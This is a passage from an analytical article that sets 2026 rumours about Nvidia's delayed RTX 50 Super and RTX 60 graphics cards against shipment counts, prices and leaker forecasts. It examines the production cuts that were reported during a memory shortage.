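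By 11 November, VideoCardz had again brought a post from the same forum to the English-language press. According to the post, Nvidia had told card makers in China that the January launch was off. Lilly reported that Nvidia had gone back to the 16GB model because GDDR7 cost too much. TechRadar quotes a translation of the post, in which Nvidia gave no "clear subsequent launch schedule", and concludes that this is a cancellation and not just a delay. But the lack of a schedule doesn't prove a cancellation. According to Ma and Liu, Nvidia had also given no new date in December 2025, and their sources still called it a delay. The November post also concerned only the 5080, so the status of the 5070 Super and 5070 Ti Super had not changed since July.

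By the start of December, Nvidia still had not announced any of these cards. The most recent reports, from late November, were about how few existing cards it would supply.

Setting the forecasts beside what happened gives some idea of how far to trust their sources.

| When | Who | Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | hongxing2020 | Launch in 2026 instead of late 2025 | Almost out of time |
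| Before CES 2026 | Benchlife | Launch between March and May 2026 | Wrong |
| November 2025 | Uniko's Hardware | Cancelled | No card released |
| November 2025 | MEGAsizeGPU | Launch in the third quarter of 2026 | Wrong |
| January 2026 | Board Channels | On hold with no date | Right so far |
| February 2026 | The Information | No release in 2026, no new date | Right so far |
| June 2026 | MEGAsizeGPU | Launch in 2026 | Almost out of time |
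| June 2026 | Moore's Law Is Dead | Launch in the fourth quarter of 2026 | Almost out of time |
| June 2026 | Benchlife | Announcement at CES 2027 | Open |
| October 2026 | Board Channels affiliate | 24GB RTX 5080 in January 2027 | Contradicted by Board Channels in November |

Nobody who named a launch date has been right yet. Those who reported that the cards were on hold have done better, partly because that forecast was easier and stays correct for as long as no card appears. Nvidia may have planned to launch in the third quarter and then in January, and changed its mind each time the price of memory rose, so outsiders can't tell whether a missed date was a bad guess or an honest leak of a plan that Nvidia later dropped.

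### The first year in three decades

Ma and Liu wrote that 2026 would be the first year in three decades in which Nvidia "hasn't released a new graphics processing unit for gaming". Outlets that repeated the claim interpreted it differently, and whether it is true depends on the interpretation. Engadget referred to new gaming chips, Tom's Guide referred to any new graphics card releases, and TechRadar specified that a refresh of an old product, such as a Super version, would count as new.

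If "new" means a chip that Nvidia has never sold before, 2026 is not the first year without a new gaming chip, because 2024 had none either. Nvidia's main gaming releases in 2024 were the three RTX 40 Super cards. The 4070 Super used the GPU of the 4070, and the other two used the GPU of the 4080. In 2017, Nvidia's only new gaming chip was in the GT 1030, a cheap entry-level card. The GTX 1080 Ti and GTX 1070 Ti, released the same year, used chips from 2016.

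Ma and Liu can't have meant the strict definition, because they presented Kicker as the new gaming chip that Nvidia was holding back, and if the leaks are right, Kicker consists of cards with the existing GB203 and GB205 chips. Under the strict definition, Nvidia could have released all three Super cards in 2026 and still had a year without a new chip.

They must have meant a new model, something with a name and specifications that Nvidia had not sold before. On that reading the three decades are exact. Nvidia's first product, the NV1, came out in 1995 and its second, the RIVA 128, in 1997, with nothing in 1996. It has released at least one new gaming model in every year since. (Nvidia only began to call its chips GPUs in 1999, so a pedant could object to the wording.)

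The last new desktop models before the gap were the RTX 5050, released in July 2025, and the RTX 5090D V2 for China, released a month later. The 9GB RTX 5050 had not appeared by July 2026, reportedly because of the same expensive modules, and Khan thought Nvidia had probably cancelled it. Lilly wrote in November that nothing had come of the Super rumours. On this reading, the claim holds for desktop cards unless there is a surprise launch in the last weeks of December.

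Laptops make the claim of a year without a new gaming chip less secure. Nvidia also sells laptop gaming GPUs under the GeForce name, and if the Super cards count as new models, so would even one laptop GPU that pairs an old chip with a different amount of memory. Nvidia also launched a new laptop platform, RTX Spark, in 2026. Tech4Gamers reports that it took up much of Nvidia's public messaging at Computex, and by November HP was using it in an Omnibook Ultra. It's reasonable to leave RTX Spark out of a count of gaming releases because it doesn't carry the GeForce name and the Omnibook is not a gaming line, though someone who plays games on one might disagree.

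### The return of the RTX 3060

The claim is false under the loosest definition of a release, which counts any card that returns to sale. Nvidia's partners brought out GeForce cards in 2026, but these used GPUs that were several years old.

| Product | What happened in 2026 | New chip or Nvidia model? |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 3050 | Returned to sale in Asia in June | Neither |
| RTX 3060 12GB | Returned to sale in Asia, then at $339 by the end of June | Neither |
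| Palit RTX 3060 Infinity 2 OC | Announced in July | Neither, though the card itself is new |
| RTX 5050 9GB | Rumoured, still unreleased in July | Would have been a new model |
| RTX 5060 12GB | Rumoured in June | Would have been a new model |
| RTX 5070 Super, 5070 Ti Super and 5080 Super | Rumoured all year, unreleased | Would have been new models |

Liu (2026), in *Memory famine compels GPU vendors to re-release 2020 graphics cards*, reported the first re-releases on 11 June. The headline dates the cards to 2020, when the RTX 30 generation began, but the RTX 3060 went on sale in February 2021. Kampman (2026), in *Legacy Nvidia RTX 3060 12GB returns to retail*, reported that the card was back at retail for $339 by 29 June. Jensen Huang had earlier called reviving older GPUs a "good idea". A week later, Lilly (2026), in *GPUs Too Expensive?*, found MSI's version in stock at the original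 2021 launch price of $329.

The RTX 3060 makes sense as the card to relaunch. It uses GDDR6, the older kind of graphics memory, so it doesn't compete for GDDR7 modules. Samsung makes its GPU on an older process, which leaves TSMC's production lines free for newer chips. The card also has 12GB of VRAM, as much as an RTX 5070 and 4GB more than an RTX 5060, although its GPU is slower than either. Khan saw the relaunch as Nvidia's attempt to keep the market stable while the Super cards were delayed.

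Palit's version of the RTX 3060 blurs the definitions a little further. On 15 July, Nasir (2026) reported in *Palit officially announces RTX 3060 return with 'new' Infinity 2 OC launch* that the board partner had given the card a new name. The product had not existed in June, but its GPU dates from 2021.

Two months after the RTX 3060 came back, its price had risen by 45%, to nearly $500 at most retailers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Resurrected RTX 3060 12GB price jumps 45%*. The RTX 5070, which has the same amount of memory and a GPU two generations newer, had launched at $549 in March 2025.

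## The cuts to production of current RTX 50 cards

One of Ma and Liu's sources said Nvidia was already "slashing" production of its current gaming chips in early February 2026, but their article gave no figure for the cut. The percentages that readers saw alongside the story came from two older rumours and measured different things.

### Two figures with different baselines

The larger figure appeared in December 2025, when someone posted on Board Channels that Nvidia planned to supply 30% to 40% fewer RTX 50 cards in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025. Benchlife repeated the claim and added, citing graphics card makers, that Nvidia would cut supply of the RTX 5070 Ti and the 16GB RTX 5060 Ti first. Overclock3D's *Nvidia plans heavy cuts to GPU supply in early 2026* cites Benchlife, and TechRadar's *Uh-oh — Nvidia could drastically reduce supply of its RTX 5000 gaming GPUs*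 cites Overclock3D, so the many articles about the 40% cut go back to one forum post and what Benchlife heard from card makers.

The claim lost detail as outlets repeated it. heise online's *GeForce graphics cards* applies it to the number of chips Nvidia has made, while the text that Overclock3D quotes is about supply. By February, PC Gamer was describing a cut of up to 40% "in 2026", without mentioning that the claim covered the first half of the year and was a comparison with 2025.

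The smaller figure came from the leaker MEGAsizeGPU in mid-January 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Gamers face another crushing blow as Nvidia allegedly slashes GPU supply*, the leaker said that Nvidia's supply of graphics chips to its board partners had fallen by 15% to 20%. TweakTown's *NVIDIA has reportedly cut GeForce RTX GPU supply by up to 20%* notes that the leaker used the past tense and cited the partners. HWCooling's *Nvidia to cut GPU production by 20%* gives the baseline only as "previous levels".

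A third figure, again from a Board Channels post, followed in late November 2026. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Cuts RTX 50-Series Supply as RTX 60-Series Faces Possible Delay* reports that partners would get 20% to 30% fewer gaming GPUs over three months, and that the post was only about China.

| Figure | Published | Origin | Period | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30–40% | December 2025 | Board Channels, Benchlife | First half of 2026 | First half of 2025 |
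| 15–20% | January 2026 | MEGAsizeGPU | Already in effect | "Previous levels" |
| No figure | February 2026 | One source of The Information | Already in effect | Not given |
| 20–30% | November 2026 | Board Channels | November 2026 to January 2027 | Not given |

The January figure is milder than the December one, and their different baselines make the gap larger than it looks. Jon Peddie Research (2025), in *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Up 27% QoQ in 2Q25*, counted 11.6 million graphics cards of all brands in the second quarter of 2025, 27% more than in the first, which puts the first half at about 20.7 million. Jon Peddie Research (2025) put the third quarter at 12.0 million and, in *PC Graphics Add-In Board Shipments Drop to 11M in Q4 2025* (2026), the fourth at 11.5 million, for a second-half total of 23.5 million.

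If Nvidia's supply moved with the market, a cut of 30% to 40% from the first half of 2025 would be a collapse of 38% to 47% from the second half. On the same assumption, if MEGAsizeGPU's "previous levels" meant late 2025, a cut of 15% to 20% would leave supply only 4% to 9% below the first half of that year, a drop most buyers might not notice.

The rumours also refer to different stages of the supply chain. Nvidia can order fewer chips from TSMC months before its partners receive fewer, and the partners can then keep shipping cards from stock for a while. The December figure was a plan that Nvidia could change.

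### Asus and the RTX 5070 Ti

Before The Information's article, the best evidence of a production cut came from confusion at Asus, which Windows Central describes as Nvidia's largest board partner. In January 2026, Hardware Unboxed, a YouTube channel that reviews PC hardware, asked Asus and other partners for RTX 5070 Ti cards to test. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia says all RTX 50-series GPUs will 'continue to ship'* reproduces the channel's account of what happened next.

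An Asus press officer replied that supply was too tight to send any and that Asus's models were "end of life", meaning it had stopped producing them. Hardware Unboxed asked Asus to clarify, and Asus confirmed this. The channel then asked retailers whether they could order the card, and they said there was no supply. After these checks, it published a video reporting that the RTX 5070 Ti had been discontinued. Notebookcheck reported that the 16GB RTX 5060 Ti was also being discontinued, which would have left the RTX 5080 as the only 16GB card in the range.

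Nvidia responded first, saying that demand was strong, memory was constrained and it was still shipping every GeForce model, according to Notebookcheck's *Nvidia says RTX 50 Series GPU shipments continue*. Asus then told Hardware Unboxed that, according to Nvidia, the 5070 Ti was not end of life, but that Asus was "streamlining some models". On 16 January, Asus said it had discontinued neither card. PC Gamer's *Asus and MSI have now both clarified the RTX 5070 Ti hasn't* quotes Asus's explanation that the channel "may have received incomplete information" from a press officer, and adds that MSI had no plans to end any model either. Hardware Unboxed promptly asked for test cards again, but had received no answer by the time Tom's Guide reported the story.

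PC Gamer's writer suspected that Nvidia had put pressure on Asus. This is a guess, but it is consistent with the order of events. PC Perspective's *That’s Not A Good Sign, ASUS Says Goodbye To RTX 5070 Ti* (2026) suggested instead that Asus wanted to save its memory for more profitable cards. Another possibility is that Asus, which sells several versions of each card with different coolers and clock speeds, dropped some versions of the 5070 Ti but not the card itself. That would fit the phrase about streamlining.

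Even in its retraction, Asus said the memory shortage had "temporarily affected production output and restocking cycles" for both cards, according to the version quoted in HotHardware's *NVIDIA Reportedly Shifted 75% Of GPU Supply To These Three RTX 50*. So three weeks before Ma and Liu's article, a named company had said on the record that it was making fewer of two RTX 50 models, or at least making them less steadily. The statement covers only one partner and two cards, and Asus called the effect temporary, but it is a better source than any of the percentages.

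It is also consistent with Nvidia's statement, which ruled out discontinuing a model but did not rule out a production cut, however large. A company that cuts monthly GPU deliveries for a card from 100,000 to 20,000 is still shipping that card. Nvidia gave The Information much the same answer in February.

### Which cards get the memory

Nvidia can also respond to a shortage by changing the mix of cards. HotHardware quotes another Board Channels post on the supply plan for the first quarter of 2026. The 8GB RTX 5060 Ti would be the main model, followed by the 8GB RTX 5060 and then the 12GB RTX 5070. According to VideoCardz, which had read the rest of the post, these three would make up about 75% of RTX 50 supply.

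A second rule in Tom's Guide, taken from another hardware site, is that Nvidia favours the more expensive of two cards with the same amount of memory. Nvidia would therefore prioritise the 8GB 5060 Ti over the 8GB 5060, and the 5080 over the two cheaper 16GB cards. That matches Benchlife's list of the first models to be cut.

The number of cards Nvidia and its partners can make from a given supply of memory depends on the mix of 8GB and 16GB models. With a hypothetical stock of 2.4 million 2GB modules, they could make 600,000 8GB cards, which need four modules each, or 300,000 16GB cards, which need eight. In practice they would make some of each.

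| Plan | Modules | 8GB cards | 16GB cards | All cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of each | 2.4 million | 200,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Three 8GB cards for every 16GB card | 2.4 million | 360,000 | 120,000 | 480,000 |
| Three to one, with 15% less memory | 2.04 million | 306,000 | 102,000 | 408,000 |

In the last row, memory has fallen by 15% and the number of 16GB cards has almost halved, yet the total number of cards is slightly higher than at the start. An analyst who counted only total cards would miss the severe shortage facing anyone looking for an RTX 5070 Ti.

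2GB modules aren't quite interchangeable, though the example treats them as if they were. PC Perspective notes that the 5070 Ti and 5060 Ti use memory rated at 28 gigabits a second, while the 5080 uses memory rated at 30. A partner can run a faster module at the lower speed but can't count on a slower one to reach the higher speed, so some of the slower modules would be unusable in a 5080.

Launch prices explain part of the reported order of the cuts. With eight memory modules, partners can build one RTX 5080 at $999, one RTX 5070 Ti at $749, two 8GB RTX 5060 Tis for $758 in total, or one 16GB RTX 5060 Ti at $429. The 16GB RTX 5060 Ti is the worst use of scarce memory. Club386's *Nvidia will make up to 40% fewer GeForce GPUs next year* applies the same reasoning to the 5080, which brings in more money for its 16GB than the cheaper cards do.

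Nvidia has less reason to cut the 5070 Ti. The card brings in about as much revenue per memory module as the 8GB 5060 Ti, and it uses a GB203 GPU with some cores switched off. Some of those chips have defects that rule them out for the 5080, which needs every core cluster to work. If Nvidia ended the 5070 Ti, it would need another use for them, which is a good reason to expect reduced supply rather than a complete stop.

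Price per module doesn't explain why the plain 5060 ranks second, since two of them bring in only $598. HotHardware attributes the ranking to Nvidia selling more mainstream cards. In the hardware survey by Steam, the largest PC games shop, the 5070 was the most common RTX 50 desktop card, followed by the 5060. Their popularity makes the 75% figure hard to interpret, because the post gives no earlier share for comparison. If the three models already accounted for 65% or 70% of supply, the change was modest.

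Moore's Law Is Dead made a much bolder claim in January, that Nvidia was "basically exiting high-end PC gaming in 2026" and restricting every card with more than 8GB. That would include the 12GB 5070, which is on the Board Channels list of favoured models, so the two accounts conflict.

### What shipped in 2026

Jon Peddie of Jon Peddie Research publishes quarterly counts of graphics card shipments, which are the nearest thing to a public test of the rumours. He counted 12.5 million cards in the second quarter of 2026 (*Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*), a 10% increase that implies about 11.4 million in the first quarter. He counted 11.2 million in the third quarter (*Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*).

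These totals include AMD and Intel cards, but market shares allow an estimate of Nvidia's portion. TechPowerUp's *Graphics Card Shipments Drop 9.9% in Q3 2026 as Buyers Pull Back* puts Nvidia's share at roughly 89% in the third quarter, down from 94% at the end of 2025, and Peddie gives the changes in between.

| Quarter | All brands | Nvidia's share | Nvidia's cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 11.5 million | 94% | 10.8 million |
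| Q1 2026 | 11.4 million | 90% | 10.2 million |
| Q2 2026 | 12.5 million | 90% | 11.2 million |
| Q3 2026 | 11.2 million | 89% | 10.0 million |

The December rumour fails this test badly. By this estimate, Nvidia alone shipped about 21.4 million cards in the first half of 2026, more than all brands together had shipped in the first half of 2025. A 30% cut would have left at most 14.5 million. According to TechPowerUp, the second quarter was also the whole market's best since early 2022. TechSpot's *GPU shipments surged 12% despite weaker PC demand and higher memory costs* (2026) reports that shipments of standalone GPU chips rose too, and were 14.1% higher in the second quarter than a year earlier.

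Production could still have fallen to some extent. Partners may have shipped cards from stock, and Peddie counts every generation, including older cards such as the RTX 3060, which returned to sale in June. But neither is likely to account for a gap of seven million cards, so either the forum poster was wrong or Nvidia dropped the plan.

The January rumour fits the shipment figures somewhat better. Nvidia's shipments fell by about 6% in the first quarter, when MEGAsizeGPU, Asus and The Information's source all described reduced supply, and its market share dropped by about four percentage points. The fall in shipments is much smaller than the rumoured 15% to 20%, though partners' stocks would have softened it, and the estimate could be off by a point or two because it relies on rounded market shares. In the next quarter, shipments rose above their late 2025 level. If "slashing" was accurate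 in February, the effect on the total number of cards was small and brief.

The counts give little evidence of whether supply moved towards 8GB cards. But Peddie mentions that sales of expensive cards jumped in the second quarter as prices rose, which is some evidence against the view that Nvidia was leaving the high end.

### Less supply or less demand

When the Board Channels rumour appeared, some writers suspected that Nvidia expected demand to fall. HotHardware's *NVIDIA May Slash GeForce RTX 50 GPU Production* argued that expensive memory would discourage people from building PCs and buying graphics cards, and that Nvidia was sensibly avoiding unsold stock. Overclock3D raised the same possibility.

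The first half of that argument was right. Peddie found that shipments of desktop processors in the second quarter of 2026 were 33% lower than a year before, but graphics card shipments were 6.6% higher. Peddie thinks people rushed to buy before prices rose further, and they could put a new card into a PC they already owned.

A fall in either supply or demand, on its own, would reduce the number of cards sold, but a fall in supply would raise prices and a fall in demand would lower them. In the first half of 2026 both prices and shipments rose, which points to rising demand. A cut in supply may have made the price increases worse, but it can't have been the main force in the market.

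In the third quarter, however, shipments fell by 9.9%, in a season when they have grown by 13.6% on average over ten years, according to Peddie (2026) in *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise*. Peddie attributes the fall mostly to weak demand: prices had risen beyond what many buyers would pay, those who had bought early were not buying again, and PC makers kept their stocks low. Peddie also lists tighter GPU supply and the lack of new products. The delayed RTX 50 Super is relevant to the lack of new products because a new card is one of the few things that gets people to replace one that still works.

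WinFuture's *Langsamer Tod der RTX-50-Serie* (2026), a German report from late November, mentions that GeForce prices had recently eased a little. Falling shipments with slightly falling prices look like weak demand, but more expensive memory also reduces sales by raising card prices, even if Nvidia never decides to make fewer cards. AMD's share also rose from 5% at the end of 2025 to about 9% in the third quarter of 2026, or from roughly 0.6 million cards to 1.0 million. If buyers had only lost interest in graphics cards, AMD's sales should have fallen too. TechPowerUp suggests that much of AMD's gain may come from the shortage of Nvidia cards, and most of Nvidia's loss did come in the first quarter, when the 5070 Ti was hard to find.

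### Prices against launch prices

Nobody disputes that the cards became more expensive. In January 2026, Tom's Guide cited price tracking by Tom's Hardware that found increases of up to 32% in the RTX 50 range. The tracking must have excluded the RTX 5090 or measured increases differently, since Notebookcheck wrote the same week that the card regularly sold for more than $3,000, at least 50% above its $1,999 launch price. Notebookcheck also relayed a claim from Wccftech's industry sources that Nvidia was absorbing part of the increase in memory costs. If so, prices might otherwise have been even higher.

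In China, prices rose more for the 16GB cards than for the 8GB ones. *5060卖4400不是顶！英伟达被曝缩减RTX 50系列显卡供货量* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 快科技, collects accounts from traders in Huaqiangbei, the electronics market in Shenzhen. They said that at the peak, the 8GB RTX 5060 Ti rose from its launch price of 3,000 yuan to between 4,300 and 4,400, or about 45%, while the 16GB version rose by 70% to 80%. The article attributes the larger increase to people buying the 16GB card for AI, but a shift of supply towards 8GB cards would have the same effect, as could the higher price of the extra memory. Traders' recollections are also weak evidence for exact prices.

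*Nvidia Reportedly Cuts Gaming GPU Supply by Up to 30%* (Faisal, 2026) reports an RTX 5090 listed in the United States for more than $6,200, over three times its launch price, but this is only one seller's asking price. The article's information about Colorful, a Chinese board partner, is more useful. In November, Colorful raised the price it charges distributors for an RTX 5080 by about $420, and for an RTX 5090D V2 by nearly $500. Wholesale prices in China therefore rose in the same month that WinFuture described a slight easing in retail prices, which tend to follow wholesale prices after a delay.

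### Nvidia's remarks and the November cut

Nvidia's managers have mostly discussed memory as a company-wide matter, but Jensen Huang, then chief executive, did discuss gaming memory at CES in January. Tom's Guide quotes him calling Nvidia a "significant consumer" of the memory used on graphics cards and saying that it had long been planning with its suppliers. This suggests that the shortage did not surprise the company, but gamers can't infer from it how many cards to expect.

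Colette Kress, still Nvidia's chief financial officer, opened the company's earnings call on 26 August 2026. According to CIO Dive, Nvidia expected memory constraints to last until the end of its fiscal 2028, in January 2028. That forecast covers all of Nvidia's products, so gaming cards could do better if Nvidia gave them a larger share of the available memory, or worse if the AI business took more.

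By the next results, on 17 November, Kress was also interim chief executive. Huang had resigned the week before, according to *Nvidia releases quarterly earnings, suggests future plans after Jensen Huang's resignation* (Revell, 2026), and returned to the job about a week later. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) quotes Kress on Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest AI system, and a product roadmap that was "on track".

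The report of the 20% to 30% cut for November to January came eight days after those results. VideoCardz called it "another" cut, but it can't be combined with January's 15% to 20% cut to put supply 32% to 44% below its old level. Nvidia's shipments rose between the two reports, so the second cut doesn't start from where the first one ended. Faisal notes that the post names no models, and Nvidia has not confirmed the cut. TechPowerUp says the company may extend it to other regions, as it has done before. If it does, the cut will reach a market where Peddie already sees buyers holding back, so even the quarter's shipment count may not show how much of any fall was Nvidia's choice rather than weaker demand.

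## The delay to the RTX 60 generation

Board partners will have to rely on a shrinking supply of RTX 50 cards until Nvidia releases the next generation. According to one of Ma and Liu's sources, Nvidia had scheduled mass production of that generation for the end of 2027. Ma and Liu added, without citing anyone, that the delay to the RTX 50 Super would push the new cards back. They expected the cards to be called RTX 60, though some outlets write RTX 6000. Nvidia has not announced a name or a date.

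### Where "2028" comes from

Other outlets inferred 2028 from the original schedule. That year is a safer guess for the start of production than for sales, because cards go on sale after production starts and nobody knows how long the delay is. A 2029 launch would also fit Ma and Liu's account.

Estimates of the time between production and sale vary. Club386 expected production at the end of 2027 to lead to a launch at CES in January 2028, weeks later. heise estimated that if production began in early 2028, the cards would go on sale from the summer, which implies a gap of about six months.

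Heise and Club386 may have understood "mass production" differently. TSMC makes chips on wafers, discs of silicon that each hold many GPUs, and a wafer takes roughly three months to pass through an advanced factory. The GPUs must then be cut out, packaged and tested before board partners build and ship the cards. Counting from the first wafers gives an interval close to heise's. Club386's few weeks would be possible only if Nvidia's schedule referred to finished GPUs or cards. The AI version of Rubin provides a rough check. Customers were due to receive it about six months or more after Jensen Huang said it was in mass production, although AI systems take longer to assemble than graphics cards.

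Club386 estimated that the RTX 60 would have gone on sale in January 2028 under the original plan, while heise estimated around the middle of 2028. Readers who saw "delayed to 2028" could have wrongly assumed that Nvidia had planned a 2027 launch. The original plan was already late, as heise pointed out. Nvidia's usual two-year cycle would have brought the new cards in January 2027.

### The earlier leak

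A month before Ma and Liu's article, the leaker kopite7kimi gave an earlier launch date. According to *Nvidia's next-gen RTX 60 series might not debut until the second half* in Tom's Hardware, kopite7kimi wrote on X that Nvidia would launch the cards in the second half of 2027, with a family of chips called GR20x.

This is hard to reconcile with production starting at the end of that year. Nvidia could have announced the cards in December 2027, or sold a token number, but it could not have stocked shops in the summer or autumn. Perhaps kopite7kimi heard when production would start and mistook that for the launch date, in which case both accounts describe the same plan. Or the leaker may have known of an older plan, since Ma and Liu's "originally" need not refer to Nvidia's first schedule.

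A later post gives the second explanation some support. In September, kopite7kimi moved the forecast to 2028 and wrote that Nvidia had delayed the chips again, according to 3DMGame's *英伟达RTX 60系列最新曝料* (2026). "Again" implies at least one earlier delay, but that could be the one Ma and Liu had reported in February, so the post doesn't show that Nvidia ever planned to sell the cards in 2027.

### The evidence for Rubin

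The name GR20x is evidence that the RTX 60 will use the Rubin design. Nvidia's current gaming chips have names like GB202 and GB203, with a B for Blackwell, so an R would naturally mean Rubin. Ma and Liu also named Rubin.

Tom's Hardware also points to some physical evidence, the unused graphics circuits that a semiconductor analyst found in 2025 in Rubin CPX, an accelerator card for AI work. An AI card doesn't need them, so Tom's Hardware argues that Nvidia must have meant to use the design for graphics as well. Nvidia could have meant it for professional graphics cards rather than gaming ones. But the professional RTX Pro 6000 uses the same graphics chips as the RTX 50 series, as heise notes, so a Rubin chip for professional graphics would probably end up in a gaming card eventually.

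Nvidia has left a data centre architecture out of its GeForce cards before, with Volta in 2017. Tom's Hardware calls such splits between data centre and gaming designs rare, and none of the later leaks suggests one this time.

### Why one delay might cause another

The passages quoted from Ma and Liu's article don't explain why the first delay would push back the next generation, but commentators have suggested several reasons.

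One is spacing, since a company that has just launched an update usually gives it time to sell before replacing it. 3DMGame's *曝RTX 50 SUPER将延期！或转战明年CES 2027* (June 2026) suggested that CES 2027 would be a good time for the Super cards, especially if the RTX 60 came much later. This is commentary, but past launches provide a rough check. The RTX 30 cards followed the RTX 20 Super by 14 months, and the RTX 50 cards followed the RTX 40 Super by 12. If the Super cards came out in January 2027, the same spacing would put the RTX 60 between January and March 2028.

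That is no later than the original plan. Club386 writes that people had expected the Super cards in the second quarter of 2026, at least 19 months before the earliest estimate for the RTX 60. Nvidia could have released them six months late and still kept its usual gap between releases. Spacing alone would therefore delay the RTX 60 only if the Super cards slipped well into 2027, and it would not matter if Nvidia dropped them.

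A memory shortage is a more convincing reason. Club386 guessed that Nvidia could not secure enough memory from Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix. According to ifeng's *消息称英伟达RTX 60与AMD RDNA 5游戏显卡将推迟至2028年发布* (2026), if a lack of DRAM was the main reason for shelving the Super cards, the RTX 60 would be in a worse position, because it will need even more. In that case the shortage caused both delays, rather than the first delay causing the second, and Ma and Liu's unsourced sentence may have conflated the two.

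The argument depends on the shortage lasting until late 2027, which several forecasts support. ifeng cites the bank Morgan Stanley, which expected contract prices for ordinary DRAM to peak in the fourth quarter of 2026 but memory for graphics cards to stay scarce for longer. It also cites an executive at Silicon Motion, a maker of controller chips for storage drives, who thought the memory shortage could last into 2028. SK Hynix expects the shortage to worsen in 2027 and continue until 2030, according to TechSpot's *Another major GPU leaker says Nvidia's RTX 6000 series may not arrive*. SK Hynix sells memory and benefits when customers expect a long shortage, but it also has direct information about demand from its own orders.

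Factory capacity is the best-sourced reason for the delay, though the sourcing dates from nine months after Ma and Liu's article. According to Sina Finance (2026), Taiwan's *Commercial Times* reported on 25 November 2026 that Nvidia might postpone mass production of the RTX 60 because demand for AI products was squeezing capacity. Taiwanese manufacturers told the paper that new orders for Nvidia's B300 AI chip took 26 to 40 weeks to arrive. TechPowerUp adds that industry sources expected Nvidia to use wafers freed from gaming chips for data centre chips.

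The RTX 60 may be more exposed to competition from Nvidia's AI products than the current cards are. NodoZone's *Las RTX 50 reducirían su suministro* (2026) reports that Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest AI system, needs TSMC's 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre processes. Tom's Hardware expects Rubin gaming chips to use a 3-nanometre process too. If so, every wafer of RTX 60 chips would take up factory time that Nvidia could use for its most profitable product.

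The *Commercial Times* reported that the existing target for mass production was the end of 2027 and that it might now slip. Ma and Liu had written in February that Nvidia's plan would slip from that same date. The match is only weak confirmation of the original schedule, because either Nvidia had kept the old target through most of 2026 or the newspaper was repeating an outdated one, perhaps from The Information itself. NodoZone stresses that the report concerned mass production and gave no launch date, a distinction some headlines blurred.

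AMD may not put much pressure on Nvidia to hurry. Notebookcheck's *Opportunity AMD will potentially fumble* argued in July that AMD could win customers if it launched its next generation in 2027 and Nvidia didn't. But two months later the leaker Kepler_L2 wrote that AMD would release only one new chip in 2027, known as AT2. TechSpot's *Nvidia and AMD's next gaming GPUs could be delayed until 2028* describes AT2 as a possible rival to the RTX 5080, which would leave the RTX 5090 without a competitor.

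### What leakers have predicted since

| Reported | Source | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | kopite7kimi | Launch in the second half of 2027 |
| 5 February | The Information | Delay from an original mass production date at the end of 2027 |
| 8 July | Moore's Law Is Dead | Probably no launch in 2027 |
| 14 September | Moore's Law Is Dead | Launch in the first half of 2027 |
| 16 September | Kepler_L2 | Launch in 2028 |
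| 21 September | kopite7kimi | Launch in 2028 |
| October | Kepler_L2 | "Good chance" of the RTX 6060 in 2029 |
| 25 November | *Commercial Times* | Mass production may slip from the end of 2027 |
| 1 December | kopite7kimi | "Some schedules now", no date |

Moore's Law Is Dead, the YouTuber who had predicted the Super cards for late 2026, has been the least consistent. In July the channel cited a source at Nvidia who did not think the RTX 60 would come out in 2027. Notebookcheck's headline said the leaker "confirms" the timeline, which is far too strong a word for one person's opinion. In mid-September, *New rumor suggests GeForce RTX 60 Series and RTX Rubin release date* (Andreadis, 2026) and other articles reported a rumour of a launch in the first half of 2027, which TechSpot traced to the same channel. A launch by June 2027 would have required Nvidia to bring production forward by many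 months during a memory shortage.

Kepler_L2 rejected that claim within two days. The leaker was answering a question on the AnandTech forums, in a thread about when OpenAI might go bankrupt, and offered no document or source. TechSpot calls Kepler_L2 "generally reliable". The leaker also conceded that prices and launch dates often change, according to Wedelek (2026), in *Nowe karty od AMD i Nvidii dopiero w 2028 roku?*

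Five days later kopite7kimi agreed on 2028. This carries more weight than another leaker's agreement would have, because kopite7kimi was giving up a public forecast. The two may still have drawn on the same source, or one may have influenced the other. 3DMGame's quotation from kopite7kimi gives no reason for the delay. TechSpot blamed the memory shortage, while Ahmed (2026), in *Nvidia's next-gen RTX 60 GPUs might not be released until 2028*, pointed to Nvidia's focus on data centre products.

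3DMGame says that kopite7kimi is known for revealing Nvidia's products months in advance and was the first to publish preliminary specifications for the RTX 50 Super. That reputation is a better reason to trust the leaker's claims about chips than about launch dates, because Nvidia settles a chip's design long before launch but can move the launch until the last few weeks. The leaked specifications for the Super cards stayed stable while successive predicted launch dates passed.

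The newest posts also come from kopite7kimi, who wrote that people could now be "optimistic" about Rubin gaming cards because some schedules existed, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 60 "Rubin" Plans Reportedly Take Shape*. Hours later, the leaker posted only the digits "2 3 4 6". TechPowerUp interprets them as four chips, GR202, GR203, GR204 and GR206, but kopite7kimi has not confirmed this. If Nvidia has drawn up schedules, it is still planning the cards, but the posts give no reason to expect an earlier or later launch. TechPowerUp also writes that leakers still disagree on whether the launch will be in late 2027 or 2028. For late 2027, it links to its coverage of the January leak, which kopite7kimi has since withdrawn.

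### How long the wait would be

The table counts calendar months from the first cards of one generation to the first cards of the next.

| Generation | First cards on sale | Months since the previous generation |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 20 | September 2018 | 28 |
| RTX 30 | September 2020 | 24 |
| RTX 40 | October 2022 | 25 |
| RTX 50 | January 2025 | 27 |
| RTX 60, Moore's Law Is Dead in September | First half of 2027 | 24–29 |
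| RTX 60, kopite7kimi in January | Second half of 2027 | 30–35 |
| RTX 60, original plan by Club386's estimate | January 2028 | 36 |
| RTX 60, heise's estimate after the delay | Summer 2028 | 41–43 |
| RTX 60, late 2028 | Second half of 2028 | 42–47 |

The four completed gaps between generations, starting from the GeForce 10 cards of May 2016, average 26 months, which matches TechSpot's figure. TechSpot, which counts only full months, calculates a gap of 41 to 47 months for a launch in the second half of 2028.

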